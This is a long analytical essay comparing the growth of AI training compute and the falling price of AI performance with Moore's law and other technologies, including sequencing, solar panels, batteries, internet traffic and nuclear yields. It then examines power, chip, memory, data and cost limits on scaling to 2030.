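| Computations per kilowatt-hour | 1946–2009 | 1.56 | 19 months | AI chips' energy efficiency, 1.40 | 0.8 |
| Fastest TOP500 machine | 1993–2013 | 1.94 | 13 months | Leading AI supercomputers, 2.5 | 1.4 |
| Fastest TOP500 machine | 2013–2026 | 1.38 | 26 months | Leading AI supercomputers, 2.5 | 2.9 |
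| World's general-purpose computing | 1986–2007 | 1.58 | 18 months | Installed base of AI chips, 3.0 | 2.4 |
| Bitcoin's hash rate | end of 2010–end of 2015 | 23 | 2.6 months | Installed base of AI chips, 3.0 | 0.3 |
| Moore's law | forecast of 1975 | 1.41 | 24 months | Largest training run, 5 | 4.6 |

AI grows more slowly than the earlier trend in all of the first five rows, which compare hardware quality. It grows faster only in rows that compare totals, and even there Bitcoin grows faster than AI. The last row has the largest ratio because it compares a total with a measure of quality.

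Unlike the number of transistors on a chip, training compute also rises when a developer buys more chips or runs them for longer. If budgets had stayed constant, better chip performance per dollar would have raised training compute about 1.49-fold a year, only 1.15 times as fast as Moore's law. Most of the remaining growth came from developers choosing to spend more.

The distinction isn't exact, because Moore's own figures included the effect of making chips larger. The chip industry also used Moore's law as a target, as Koomey and colleagues note, so the pace partly reflected how much companies chose to invest. But chip size is limited, and the 20-fold increase in area from 1959 to 1975 took 16 years. Spending on the largest training runs grows 3.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's dashboard, a rate that produces a 20-fold increase in under two and a half years.

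Supercomputers outpaced Moore's law in the same way until 2008, then lost most of that lead when buyers began adding processors more slowly.

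## Comparison with technologies outside computing

Most technologies improve much more slowly than computer chips, which makes Moore's law a demanding benchmark. But few people have measured how fast other technologies improve, because doing so takes decades of consistent performance records, which many fields lack.

### Improvement rates from patents

*Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020) uses American patents to estimate how fast technologies improve. The patents in the data were classified under both an American system and an international one. The researchers treated the patents shared by one American and one international class as a single technology, or "domain". For example, the two classes for internal-combustion engines share 20,575 patents. The researchers dropped overlaps smaller than chance would produce and those with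 fewer than 100 patents. The remaining 1,757 domains contained 97% of the 5.1 million patents in the data, which ran from 1976 to 2015.

Singh and colleagues then used the citations among each domain's patents to estimate how fast the domain improves. A patent is central if it lies on many of the citation chains that connect earlier inventions to later ones. Researchers had already measured the improvement of 30 technologies directly, and among these the average centrality of a technology's patents had a correlation of 0.8 with the logarithm of its improvement rate. Singh and colleagues fitted a line to these 30 technologies and used it to estimate the rest. Technologies with central patents may improve faster because they benefit more from advances in other fields.

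They express each rate as a percentage, k, in the formula

performance after t years = starting performance × e^(kt)

so k is a logarithmic growth rate. Integrated chips have a k of 36.5%, or 1.44-fold growth a year. The yearly factors below are calculated from the published values of k.

| Domain | k | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Network management software | 228.8% | 9.9-fold |
| Data management software | 178.1% | 5.9-fold |
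| Semiconductor devices | 42.6% | 1.53-fold |
| Integrated chips | 36.5% | 1.44-fold |
| Internal-combustion engines | 14.0% | 1.15-fold |
| Batteries and fuel cells | 13.3% | 1.14-fold |
| Electric motors | 8.8% | 1.09-fold |
| Pharmaceuticals | 7.1% | 1.07-fold |
| Candles | 2.8% | 1.03-fold |

The average domain improves at 19% a year, and more than 60% of domains improve at less than 12.5%. Only 201 of the 1,757 domains improve faster than integrated chips, and the 20 fastest all involve software. The performance per dollar of AI chips grows 1.49-fold a year, which is a continuous growth rate (k) of 40%. This puts AI hardware in the fastest-improving ninth of technologies, about level with other chips.

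The highest rates are the least certain. Magee and other colleagues measured 28 technologies directly in 2016 and found rates between 3% and 65%, so an estimate of 229% is far outside the range on which the method was tested. The top-ranked technology also changed between versions of the study. MIT News' *A comprehensive study of technological change* describes the later version and gives a maximum of 216%, for a different kind of software.

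Singh and colleagues found almost no relation between a domain's improvement rate and its number of patents, which they use as a rough measure of research effort and investment. Most of the growth in training compute, by contrast, comes from spending. Training compute measures how much computation a developer uses, while the patent study estimates how much a technology's performance improves. If the fivefold yearly growth in training compute were an improvement rate, k would be 161%, and only 16 of the domains would be faster.

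### Sequencing, solar panels and batteries

A few technologies have price records good enough for a direct comparison. The US National Human Genome Research Institute has tracked what its sequencing centres spend to sequence a human genome. Our World in Data has joined several price series for solar panels. In a 2021 paper, Micah Ziegler and Jessika Trancik assembled lithium-ion battery prices from many sources. The last column shows how fast the amount a dollar buys has grown.

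| Technology | Period | Change in price | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequencing a human genome | September 2001–May 2022 | $95 million to $525 | 1.8-fold |
| Solar panels, per watt | 1976–2019 | $106 to $0.38 | 1.14-fold |
| Lithium-ion cells, per unit of energy stored | 1992–2016 | down 13% a year | 1.15-fold |

Solar panels and batteries are well known for falling in price, but on a logarithmic scale both improved at only about a third of the rate of AI chips. They changed the energy industry because they kept improving for decades. Ziegler and Trancik estimate that battery prices fell by 13% a year. Because more compact batteries are more useful, they also give a figure that accounts for the energy stored per litre, which is 17% a year.

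Sequencing is the only one of the three that has outpaced AI chips, and it did so in a burst. From 2001 to October 2007, a dollar bought about 1.5 times as much sequencing each year. The centres then switched to machines that read huge numbers of DNA fragments at once, and the cost of a genome fell from $7.1 million to about $29,000 in three years, or 6.3-fold a year. Since then the rate has averaged 1.4-fold a year, the same as Moore's law. Measuring only from 2007 to 2010 would therefore show sequencing improving more than five times as fast as Moore's law, a pace that did not continue over the following decade.

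### The price of reaching a fixed score

In September 2026 Epoch AI published a similar measurement for AI, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026). It tracks the cost of a given level of performance since 2023 on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill. For each date, Roodman looked for the cheapest way to reach a fixed score with any company's model. A model with a higher price per token can therefore be the cheapest if it uses fewer tokens to answer.

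The cost fell by an average of 47% a quarter. At that rate, about 8% of the original cost (0.53⁴) remains after a year, a 13-fold fall. Costs fell by 39–43% a quarter on games and by 50–52% on mathematics, according to the summary of *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026). Less detailed evidence suggests a similar pace since November 2021, when OpenAI made GPT-3 generally available.

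The study's main example uses GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology at PhD level. In January 2025, scoring 75% cost about 30 cents a question with a model labelled o3 in the study. Just under 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored as well for 0.04 cents a question, a 725-fold fall by the study's calculation. That is about 80-fold a year, which is far from typical of the study's results.

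Costs also fell unevenly. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast it could reshape* (2026) reports that costs on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard math problems, changed little between 2025 and 2026 and then dropped sharply in mid-2026.

The price of a given level of performance falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, by 66% a quarter, or 75-fold a year. Two years later it falls by 32% a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye describe this as half as fast, which is true of the quarterly percentages, but the logarithmic rate is only 0.36 times the initial one. One explanation they offer is that the first company to reach a level can briefly charge a premium, until competitors and better methods bring the price down.

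### Whether the comparison with other technologies holds

Roodman and Bye put the fall in AI's price at four times the speed of DNA sequencing, six times that of computing, 18 times that of lithium batteries and 54 times that of electricity in the century to 1973. "Times as fast" could mean several things, but the ratios can be checked. If they compare logarithmic rates, then

yearly factor of the other technology = 13^(1/ratio)

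The table compares the results with price records. Its figures for computing and batteries come from TechSpot's account of the study's data. According to that account, computing became hundreds of billions of times cheaper in about 60 years, and batteries became about 100 times cheaper between 1991 and 2024.

| Technology | Ratio | Implied growth per year | Growth per year from price records |
|---|---|---|---|
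| DNA sequencing | 4 | 1.90-fold | 1.80-fold |
| Computing | 6 | 1.53-fold | 1.54- to 1.58-fold |
| Lithium batteries | 18 | 1.15-fold | 1.15-fold |
| Electricity | 54 | 1.05-fold | – |

The match is close enough to settle the question, since rounding the ratios to whole numbers explains the small differences. Ratios of yearly factors would make no sense, because dividing 13 by 18 gives 0.72, which would mean that batteries had become more expensive every year.

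The arithmetic is sound, but the periods compared are very different. The AI data cover about three years of a young technology, while the battery series covers 33 years and the computing series covers six decades, ending in 2001. The cost of DNA sequencing fell 6.3-fold a year over its fastest three years, and measured against that rate, AI's lead shrinks from four times to 1.4 times. Nordhaus found that computing per dollar grew 2.1-fold a year from 1985 to 1995, and AI prices have fallen 3.5 times as fast. AI is still ahead in both comparisons, but by less than the headline ratios suggest. If AI prices eventually settle at a decline of 4.7-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI finds two years after a performance level is first reached, they will be falling more slowly than sequencing costs did at their fastest.

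### What a cheaper result measures

Better hardware explains only a small part of the fall in the price of achieving a fixed score. If the performance per dollar of AI chips grows 1.49-fold a year, it accounts for 16% of a 13-fold annual price fall, measured on a logarithmic scale. The remaining 8.7-fold fall comes from better algorithms, smaller models, shorter answers and lower profit margins.

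Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, tried to separate these causes. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price any provider charged, then used a regression to estimate how the cost of achieving a given score changed over time. Among models with the best available combinations of score and price, that cost fell 5- to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. To isolate technical progress, they looked at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Many companies sell access to the same open-weight model, so competition keeps its price close to the cost of running it. After dividing out hardware improvements, they attributed the remaining fall of about threefold a year to algorithms, broadly defined to include better training data and model designs.

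The price of results measures improvement in AI more directly than training compute does, and would have been better evidence for Bremmer and Suleyman's claim about AI's "rate of improvement". A 13-fold yearly fall in price is 7.4 times as fast as Moore's law with a 24-month doubling time, and even threefold yearly algorithmic progress is 3.2 times as fast.

The price of a result and the amount of training compute can also move in opposite directions, so neither can be calculated from the other. A better algorithm produces the same result with less computing, which lowers the price and, other things equal, the amount of compute. But a developer can also train a small model for longer, or on text written by a larger model, so that it performs as well as a larger one and costs less to run. The price of a result then falls because training compute has risen.

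Although the price of a given level of performance has fallen, Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running frontier models on benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models were larger and generated longer chains of reasoning. About half of the measured progress on GPQA Diamond coincided with higher spending per question. *AI智力进入大降价时代* (2026), a news article by 爱范儿, describes the same contrast across the industry, with AI becoming more expensive to produce and cheaper to use.

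### Subsidies, benchmarks and real work

AI companies lose money, so subsidies from investors could account for some of the fall in price. Nils Lehr, a reader commenting on Roodman and Bye's summary, expected the curve to be much flatter if it included the losses. But subsidies exaggerate the rate of decline only if they cover a growing share of costs, because a constant share lowers the first and last prices by the same factor. If companies had charged their full costs in 2023 and only a tenth of them three years later, the 2,200-fold fall in price over that time would mean that costs fell 220-fold, or sixfold a year. That is still four times as fast as the long-run trend in computing.

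Open-weight models offer another test, because the companies that host them compete on price and have less reason to sell at a loss. Gundlach and colleagues found that prices for closed models fell only slightly faster than prices for open ones. An exception was a group of closed models with middling scores on GPQA Diamond. Their prices dropped suddenly while those of comparable open models did not, and the researchers suspect that competition caused the drop.

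The objection that benchmarks differ from real work is harder to answer. Another reader, writing as Mira, pointed out that finishing a real task also takes retries, software to connect and check the steps, and a person to approve the result. These may not get cheaper as fast as the model does. If the model accounts for half the cost of a task and becomes 13 times cheaper while the other costs stay the same, the total falls by only 46%, and further cuts to the model's price can save at most about another 4% of the original cost.

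Developers may also train models to do well on particular tests, which makes a cheap model look more capable than it is. Epoch AI acknowledges this possibility, according to 爱范儿. Roodman and Bye call benchmarks "an imperfect proxy" and think their numbers are reasonably representative but not exact.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, collected about 21,000 posted prices for 3,208 models and estimated each model's quality from its scores on many benchmarks. The price of a given quality fell by 0.73 log points a year, so a dollar bought 2.1 times as much each year as the year before. Leaving out benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data barely changed the ranking of the models, but it changed the estimated annual price decline by 0.49 log points. A stable ranking therefore doesn't make a price index reliable, because the index also depends on how far apart the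 models are in quality.

That index measures the price per token. Zhu found that the price per completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models increased token use faster than the price per token fell. This seems to contradict the Epoch AI study, which also counts the cost of whole answers. The most likely explanation is that Epoch AI follows the cheapest model able to reach a given score, while Zhu's index covers the whole market, including models that few cost-conscious buyers would choose. Similarly, Gundlach and colleagues' estimates fell by almost half when they included models that were not the best value.

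*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) gives a third estimate. Its price index holds capability, speed and several other features constant, and weights each model by its usage. From February 2024 to October 2026, the index fell 71% a year, but the average price paid per token fell only 17% a year. Individual models hardly became cheaper after release. Prices fell mainly because buyers moved to new models that offered more for the money, often choosing better models instead of cheaper ones.

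The table converts these results to a common form. The last column compares each with computing, using the 1.53-fold yearly growth implied by Epoch AI's ratio.

| Measure | Growth per year in what a dollar buys | Speed relative to computing |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest way to reach a fixed score (Roodman and Bye) | 13-fold | 6.0 |
| Fixed score, best-value models (Gundlach and colleagues) | 5- to 10-fold | 3.8–5.4 |
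| Price per token adjusted for capability and other features (*Economic Depreciation*) | 3.4-fold | 2.9 |
| Price per token adjusted for quality (Zhu) | 2.1-fold | 1.7 |
| Average price paid per token, unadjusted (*Economic Depreciation*) | 1.2-fold | 0.4 |

Epoch AI's estimate from March 2025 was higher than any of these. It put the fall in the price of reaching a given level of performance at between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. The price of matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. The analysis used prices per token, which exaggerate the gain when newer models write longer answers. Epoch AI also doubted at the time that the fastest falls would last.

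The first two rows are relevant to a buyer who needs a particular level of performance and will switch to whichever model is cheapest. They support the claim that AI is becoming cheaper faster than earlier technologies did. There is only weak evidence that ordinary buyers have seen prices fall by anything like 13-fold a year.

### Internet traffic

Training compute is an amount, not a measure of how good a technology is, so Internet traffic in the 1990s is a closer parallel than prices or performance. In April 1998 the US Department of Commerce made the famous claim that this traffic was doubling every 100 days, and executives at the telecommunications company WorldCom made similar statements. That rate equals 12.5-fold growth a year and is, by coincidence, almost the same as the one OpenAI reported for training compute in 2018, a doubling every 3.4 months, or 103 days.

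Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko of AT&T Labs checked the claim in 1998 and updated their figures in later papers. They estimated how much data crossed the main American networks each December, using published statistics for the early years and network capacity and other evidence for the later ones.

| December | Traffic (terabytes a month) |
|---|---|
| 1990 | 1.0 |
| 1991 | 2.0 |
| 1992 | 4.4 |
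| 1993 | 8.3 |
| 1994 | 16.3 |
| 1996 | 1,500 |
| 1997 | 2,500–4,000 |
| 1998 | 5,000–8,000 |
| 1999 | 10,000–16,000 |
| 2000 | 20,000–35,000 |

Internet traffic doubled every year until 1994, grew about 92-fold in the next two years, and then returned to roughly yearly doubling. Growth in 1995 and 1996 averaged 9.6-fold a year, so the popular claim was nearly true in those two years. Web browsers had brought pictures to the Internet, and large online services were connecting millions of customers to it. The figures probably overstate the growth in this period, because those up to 1994 cover only a government-funded research network and the later ones include commercial networks.

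By the time the claim that internet traffic doubled every 100 days became famous, traffic was growing much more slowly. At the claimed rate, it would have grown about 25,000-fold from the end of 1996 to the end of 2000, to more than 37 million terabytes a month. It actually grew between 13-fold and 23-fold. Meanwhile, telecommunications companies laid far more optical fibre than they could use. Odlyzko later argued that belief in the false growth rate contributed to this overinvestment and the crash that followed.

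Training compute has a history similar to that of Internet traffic. It grew about tenfold a year for roughly five years, and people continued to quote that rate after growth had slowed. But its slowdown was milder. On a logarithmic scale, fivefold growth a year is 70% as fast as tenfold, while the yearly doubling of Internet traffic was only 27% as fast as a doubling every 100 days.

### The largest nuclear explosions

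The largest training run, like the largest nuclear explosion, is a record set by a single project. The table lists a sequence of record explosions from 1945 to 1961, with American yields taken from the US Department of Energy's list of tests. A kiloton is the energy released by 1,000 tons of TNT.

| Date | Test | Yield (kilotons) | Growth per year since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1945 | Trinity (US) | 21 | – |
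| May 1948 | Yoke (US) | 49 | 1.4-fold |
| May 1951 | George (US) | 225 | 1.7-fold |
| November 1952 | Mike (US) | 10,400 | 13-fold |
| March 1954 | Bravo (US) | 15,000 | 1.3-fold |
| October 1961 | Tsar Bomba (Soviet Union) | 50,000 | 1.2-fold |

The record yield grew about 2,400-fold over the whole period, or 1.6-fold a year, doubling every 17 months. That is faster than Moore's law but much slower than the growth of training compute. Most of the growth in yield came in a single step, when the United States tested the first full-scale hydrogen bomb. Earlier weapons released most of their energy by splitting heavy atoms. A hydrogen bomb uses such an explosion to fuse light atoms, which allows far larger yields.

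Forecasts of the record nuclear yield could have been much too high or much too low. The record grew 2.3-fold a year from the Trinity test to the Mike test, and at that rate it would have reached about 22,000 megatons by the end of October 1961, some 440 times the actual figure. In 1951, someone who understood the practical limits of fission bombs might have predicted that growth was nearly over, but the record jumped 46-fold a year later.

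The record for explosive yield has stood since 1961 because governments no longer wanted to break it, although larger bombs were technically possible. Soviet engineers had designed the Tsar Bomba for 100 megatons and reduced its yield for the test. But a bomb of that size was too heavy to be a practical weapon, and as missiles became more accurate, armed forces preferred several smaller warheads to one large one. In 1963 the main nuclear powers also agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, where such explosions had taken place.

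### Small starting points

Any quantity that starts near zero can have a very high growth rate at first. Suppose a company makes one machine in its first year and increases its output by 100 machines each year after. Output grows 101-fold in the second year, twofold in the third, 1.5-fold in the fourth and only 1.1-fold in the eleventh. The first growth rate is so high mostly because the company made so little at the start.

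Bitcoin's first full year was an extreme case of growth from a small base. Training compute had a small base in a different sense, because early deep-learning systems used very little of the existing hardware. Growth from a small base is real, but part of it comes from using spare capacity that won't be available later.

When only one expensive model can reach a given score, the price of reaching it starts very high, and almost any competitor lowers it sharply. This fits Epoch AI's finding that the price drops fastest at first. A study that keeps adding higher performance levels will keep adding these steep early falls, so the average rate of decline can stay high even though the price of each level falls more and more slowly.

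### S-shaped growth

Growth that runs into a limit often follows an S-shaped curve, nearly exponential at first and then flattening. The standard version is the logistic curve, in which the growth rate shrinks as the quantity N approaches its ceiling K:

logarithmic growth rate = r × (1 − N/K)

Here r is the rate when N is very small. If r corresponds to fivefold growth a year, the curve behaves as follows.

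| Share of the ceiling reached | Current growth per year |
|---|---|
| 1% | 4.9-fold |
| 10% | 4.3-fold |
| 25% | 3.3-fold |
| 50% | 2.2-fold |
| 75% | 1.5-fold |
| 90% | 1.2-fold |

When a quantity following a logistic curve is at 1% of its ceiling and growing fivefold a year, its growth looks exponential, but it will reach half the ceiling in under three years. Even then, it will be only a factor of two below the exponential trend. Estimates of training compute are often wrong by that much, so a forecaster who relied on the data alone might not notice the limit until the quantity was halfway to it. The early data are also of little use for estimating the ceiling, because two logistic curves with the same starting point and early growth rate are almost identical until the lower one begins to slow, even if their ceilings differ by a factor of 100.

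Whether technologies follow S-curves depends on what is measured. Singh and colleagues argue that performance doesn't follow an S-curve over the long term. In the studies they review, improvement tends to flatten for one company's products or one generation of a component, while the technology as a whole keeps improving when a new design takes over. They cite Doyne Farmer and François Lafond, who found that long-run performance trends look like random fluctuations around an exponential. Solar panels and computing have kept improving in this way for decades.

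Amounts are more likely to reach a limit, because they depend on money, materials and demand. Growth in the number of personal computers, for example, slowed sharply after the mid-1980s, while the machines kept getting faster. Training compute combines both kinds of growth. The part from better chips resembles the trends that have lasted for decades. The rest comes mainly from larger budgets and longer training runs, and how long that can continue depends on limits that can't be predicted from a growth curve.

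## What could slow the growth

Training compute has grown mainly because developers spend more on each run and let it last longer. Runs are already close to their maximum useful length of nine months, so further growth depends mainly on money and on the supply of chips, buildings and electricity. Since 2018, forecasters have expected one of these to run short.

### Forecasts that cost would end the trend

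Two months after OpenAI published its 2018 analysis, Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, asked how long anyone could afford such growth. He used OpenAI's original doubling time of 3.5 months, which is about tenfold growth a year, and assumed that computing would become ten times cheaper every 4 to 12 years. On these figures, the cost of the largest experiment would rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. (He made a small error in combining the two rates, and correcting it shortens all his periods by 7–8%.)

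Carey put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at about $10 million and set two ceilings. A company might spend $20 billion on one experiment, roughly the yearly research budget of Amazon or Google at the time. The US government might spend $200 billion, or 1% of GDP, the share it had once spent on the Manhattan Project. The time left is then

years = log₁₀(ceiling / present cost) × years per tenfold rise in cost

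By this estimate, the trend could last 3.7 to 4.6 years for a company and 4.9 to 6.0 years for the government. If new hardware made computing another 1,000 times cheaper, it could last three or four years more. Carey concluded that the trend would end within 3.5 to 10 years.

Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, repeated the exercise with a 3.4-month doubling time and the rental price of Google's chips. On that trend, a model at the end of 2021 would have used just over a million petaflop/s-days of computing and cost more than $450 million. They assumed the price of computing stayed constant and compared the rising cost with the costs of large scientific projects.

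| Benchmark | Cost | Date the trend would reach it |
|---|---|---|
| National Ignition Facility, a fusion laboratory | $3.5 billion | October 2022 |
| Search for the Higgs boson | $13.25 billion | May 2023 |
| One year of the Apollo programme, at the same share of GDP | $450 billion | October 2024 |
| Total US GDP | – | June 2026 |

Cheaper computing would hardly have slowed the rise in cost. Even if the amount of computing a dollar buys doubled every two years, the cost of the largest model would double every 4.0 months instead of every 3.4, and would pass US GDP in May 2027.

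Lohn and Musser also estimated that data centres received 35 million AI chips a year and used each for three years. By December 2025, a single model on the trend line would have needed all of these chips for three years. Their count was about ten times too high. They assumed that 28 million Nvidia chips a year went to data centres, whereas Epoch AI later cited shipments of 2.64 million for 2022. But at the trend's growth rate, correcting this error moves the date only about a year earlier.

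Both forecasts were right that the 3.4-month doubling could not last. It had already ended around 2018, as Lohn and Musser suspected, because GPT-3 had used less than a fifth of the compute their trend line predicted. Compute then kept growing about fivefold a year. By the end of 2025, their trend line would have reached about 1.5 × 10³⁰ FLOP, some 3,000 times the estimate for Grok 4.

Their estimate for GPT-4 was much better. They calculated that a version with 100 times as many parameters as GPT-3 would need at least 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about twice the later estimate for the actual model. They were too pessimistic about communication between chips, which they called arguably the main obstacle to larger models. The largest language model they discussed was trained on 4,480 GPUs, while OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000.

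Budgets also grew more than Carey's ceilings allowed for. The $50 billion that OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026 is two and a half times his $20 billion ceiling for a company, though that money is not for a single run. The cost argument still applies at the slower growth rate, but the dates are later. If the cost of the largest run grows 3.5-fold a year from the $500 million estimated for Grok 4, it will reach $20 billion in mid-2028 and $200 billion in spring 2030. In 2022 Epoch AI made the same argument with a six-month doubling time. It expected compute to take more than 20 months to double once budgets grew only as fast as the economy.

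### Epoch AI's study of scaling to 2030

Later forecasters paid more attention to physical limits. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (2024) examined whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. It concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by then. That is 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4, about the same increase as from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The study estimated the largest run that each of four constraints would allow.

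| Constraint | Supply for one run by 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1–5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power at sites across the United States | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Communication delays | – | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

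Epoch AI expected power to run short first, then chips. It left open whether anyone would spend the hundreds of billions of dollars the necessary cluster would cost.

The estimates for power and chips assume that one developer can concentrate a great deal of computing on one run. In the central case, the largest company has a third of the supply and uses 80% of it for training, so a single run gets about 26% of the total. Developers have so far concentrated their computing much less. OpenAI had 10–15% of the world's operating capacity at the end of 2025, and final training runs took about 7% of its compute spending in 2024. These estimates therefore describe what a determined developer could do.

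The rough estimates of GPT-6 Astra's training compute range from 7 × 10²⁶ to 2.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. From there, the largest training run would have to grow 3.3-fold to 4.4-fold a year to reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by mid-2030. By the same estimates, the largest run grew 2.7-fold to 3.8-fold a year between GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra.

### Electricity and construction

Epoch AI based its power estimate on the training of Llama 3.1 405B, which used 16,000 chips and needed about 27 megawatts, including cooling and other equipment. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is 5,000 times as large. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, 8-bit arithmetic to double that efficiency, and runs to last three times as long. Together these reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would require about 200 times as much power as Llama's training, or 6 gigawatts.

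The largest sites are growing quickly towards the study's 6 GW, of which about 5 GW would power computing equipment and the rest cooling and other overheads. Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses, had about 1.04 GW for computing equipment in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The city of San Diego uses about 0.8 GW on average. If the capacity of the largest site keeps doubling every ten months, it will reach 5 GW in autumn 2028.

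Known plans for data centres imply slower growth, but they are only weak evidence of a slowdown. The largest planned site that Epoch AI lists, a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, should reach 2.263 GW in May 2028. This implies that the power of the largest site doubles every 17 months and reaches 5 GW only around the end of 2029. But according to Epoch AI's dashboard, companies can build a gigawatt-scale data centre in about 2.1 years, so they don't need to have started work yet on sites that will open in 2029.

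The cost of power plants is unlikely to slow the growth of AI computing power. In 2024 a gas plant cost about $900 per kilowatt without carbon capture, or $2,500 with it, whereas H100 chips cost about $17,000 per kilowatt of power they needed. Paying for all its own power plants and fuel would have added about 20% to a developer's hardware costs. Epoch AI expected this to rise to 40% by 2030 as chips became cheaper relative to the power they use.

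The time it takes to build and connect new power supplies is a bigger problem. Developers can build gas and solar plants in under two years, but a new transmission line takes about ten, and new power plants were waiting an average of five years to connect to the American grid. Transformers could take two years to arrive. The United States has expanded its power capacity quickly before, adding a net 250 GW of gas power between 2000 and 2010.

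Some projects are already late. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Microsoft lowered its planned capital spending for the year from $175 billion to $170 billion because of delays in "third party capacity deliveries". Microsoft had the money but couldn't spend it on time. The blogger Alderson thinks that most delayed data centres are waiting for power, chips, memory or construction workers, and that press reports too often blame a lack of finance.

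### Chips, packaging and memory

To make an AI chip, manufacturers join a processor to stacks of fast memory, called high-bandwidth memory, in a step called advanced packaging. Epoch AI found in 2024 that packaging and memory limited output more than processor production did. The 2 million H100 chips expected that year would use only about 5% of the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC's capacity for that generation of processors. TSMC was expanding its main packaging process from about 15,000 silicon wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 34,000 a month at the end of 2024, and planned growth of 60% a year through 2026.

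Epoch AI used these plans to project that production of AI chips would grow by 30–100% a year, and that each year's new chips would be 44% faster than the previous year's. Together, these rates would make the computing power produced grow 1.9-fold to 2.9-fold a year. Actual sales have grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, in the upper half of that range. Chip makers can't sell an AI processor without packaging and memory, so the supply of both must have kept up with this growth.

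The world's supply of chips is also ahead of what the study required. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need almost 20 million H100-equivalents. If one developer can get a fifth of the world's supply, that supply must reach about 100 million. Chip makers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025, including about 13 million that year. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the total will pass 100 million in 2027. If sales stopped growing after 2026, the total would still pass 100 million in 2028.

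Memory is the most visibly strained part of the supply chain. High-bandwidth memory is a form of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, and much of its early growth came from converting production lines that had made DRAM for other products. The price of one common type of DRAM rose from $110 to $415 between May and December 2025, according to Alderson. The investment bank Jefferies, quoted in *AI Capex Boom Strains Hyperscalers' Cash Flow, DRAM Makers Gain Power* (2026), says suppliers have unusual power over prices partly because only three remain.

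The market researcher IDC estimates that AI orders and supply agreements now take up about half of the available memory capacity. AI companies can therefore at most double their use of memory by outbidding makers of phones and computers. Further growth would require manufacturers to build new factories. So far, the memory shortage has raised prices but has not stopped AI chip sales from growing.

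### Training data and communication delays

Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens of text, 30 times as many as the largest known training sets of 2024. Under DeepMind's Chinchilla scaling rule, developers get the best result from a given amount of compute by increasing parameters and training tokens in proportion. Using 30 times as much data would therefore mean using 30 times as many parameters and 900 times as much compute. The text on the indexed web would thus support a training run of about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP, less than half of the 2 × 10²⁹ in the conclusion of Epoch AI's study.

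Images, video and audio could supply the rest of the training data, but nobody knows how much a model learns from a second of video compared with a sentence. This is the main reason the range for data spans more than three orders of magnitude. Developers can also have models write training text. Epoch AI calculated that producing this text could take about as much compute as training on it, which would double the total. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero is an extreme precedent. Generating its games took roughly 100 times as much compute as training its network.

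The data estimate is hard to check in 2026 because leading companies no longer disclose the size of their training sets. Reinforcement learning makes the shortage of text less important, but it needs a supply of well-designed tasks.

Communication delays limit how large a training run can be, even if more chips are added. A model learns from its data in batches and updates its parameters after each one, so it must finish one batch before starting the next. Each layer adds a delay of at least about 110 microseconds per batch when eight chips in one server share the work, and closer to 400 microseconds when the work is spread over many servers. Larger models have more layers and train on more data, so they need more batches and each batch takes longer. Epoch AI calculated that, with batches of 60 million tokens, a nine-month run could reach about 6 × 10³¹ FLOP with the shorter delay and 7 ×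 10³⁰ with the longer one.

Developers can raise this limit by using larger batches, but beyond a certain size the model learns little more from a larger batch. Distance between sites matters less, since even an 11,000-kilometre fibre-optic loop joining data centres across the United States would add only about a tenth of a second to each update.

According to a later Epoch AI analysis, *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, moving data between and within chips begins to limit training beyond 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a tenth of the run that the 2030 study judged feasible. Much larger batches might overcome the problem. This limit is still roughly 10 to 30 times the estimates of GPT-6 Astra's training compute. At fivefold growth a year, the largest runs would reach it in about one and a half to two years.

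### The limit on developers' share of the world's chips

Growth at the leading developers could slow even without any of these physical constraints. In May 2026, Josh You of Epoch AI argued that their recent pace is temporary because it depends on their having started with a small share of the world's computing power.

OpenAI has been outgrowing the world's installed base, and You thinks Anthropic is probably growing even faster, which is possible only while they can keep taking a larger share of the total. In his example, two companies together hold 20% of the world's AI computing and grow fourfold a year, as OpenAI did, while the total grows threefold. Their share is then

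share after t years = 20% × (4/3)^t

| Years | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 20% | 27% | 36% | 47% | 63% | 84% |

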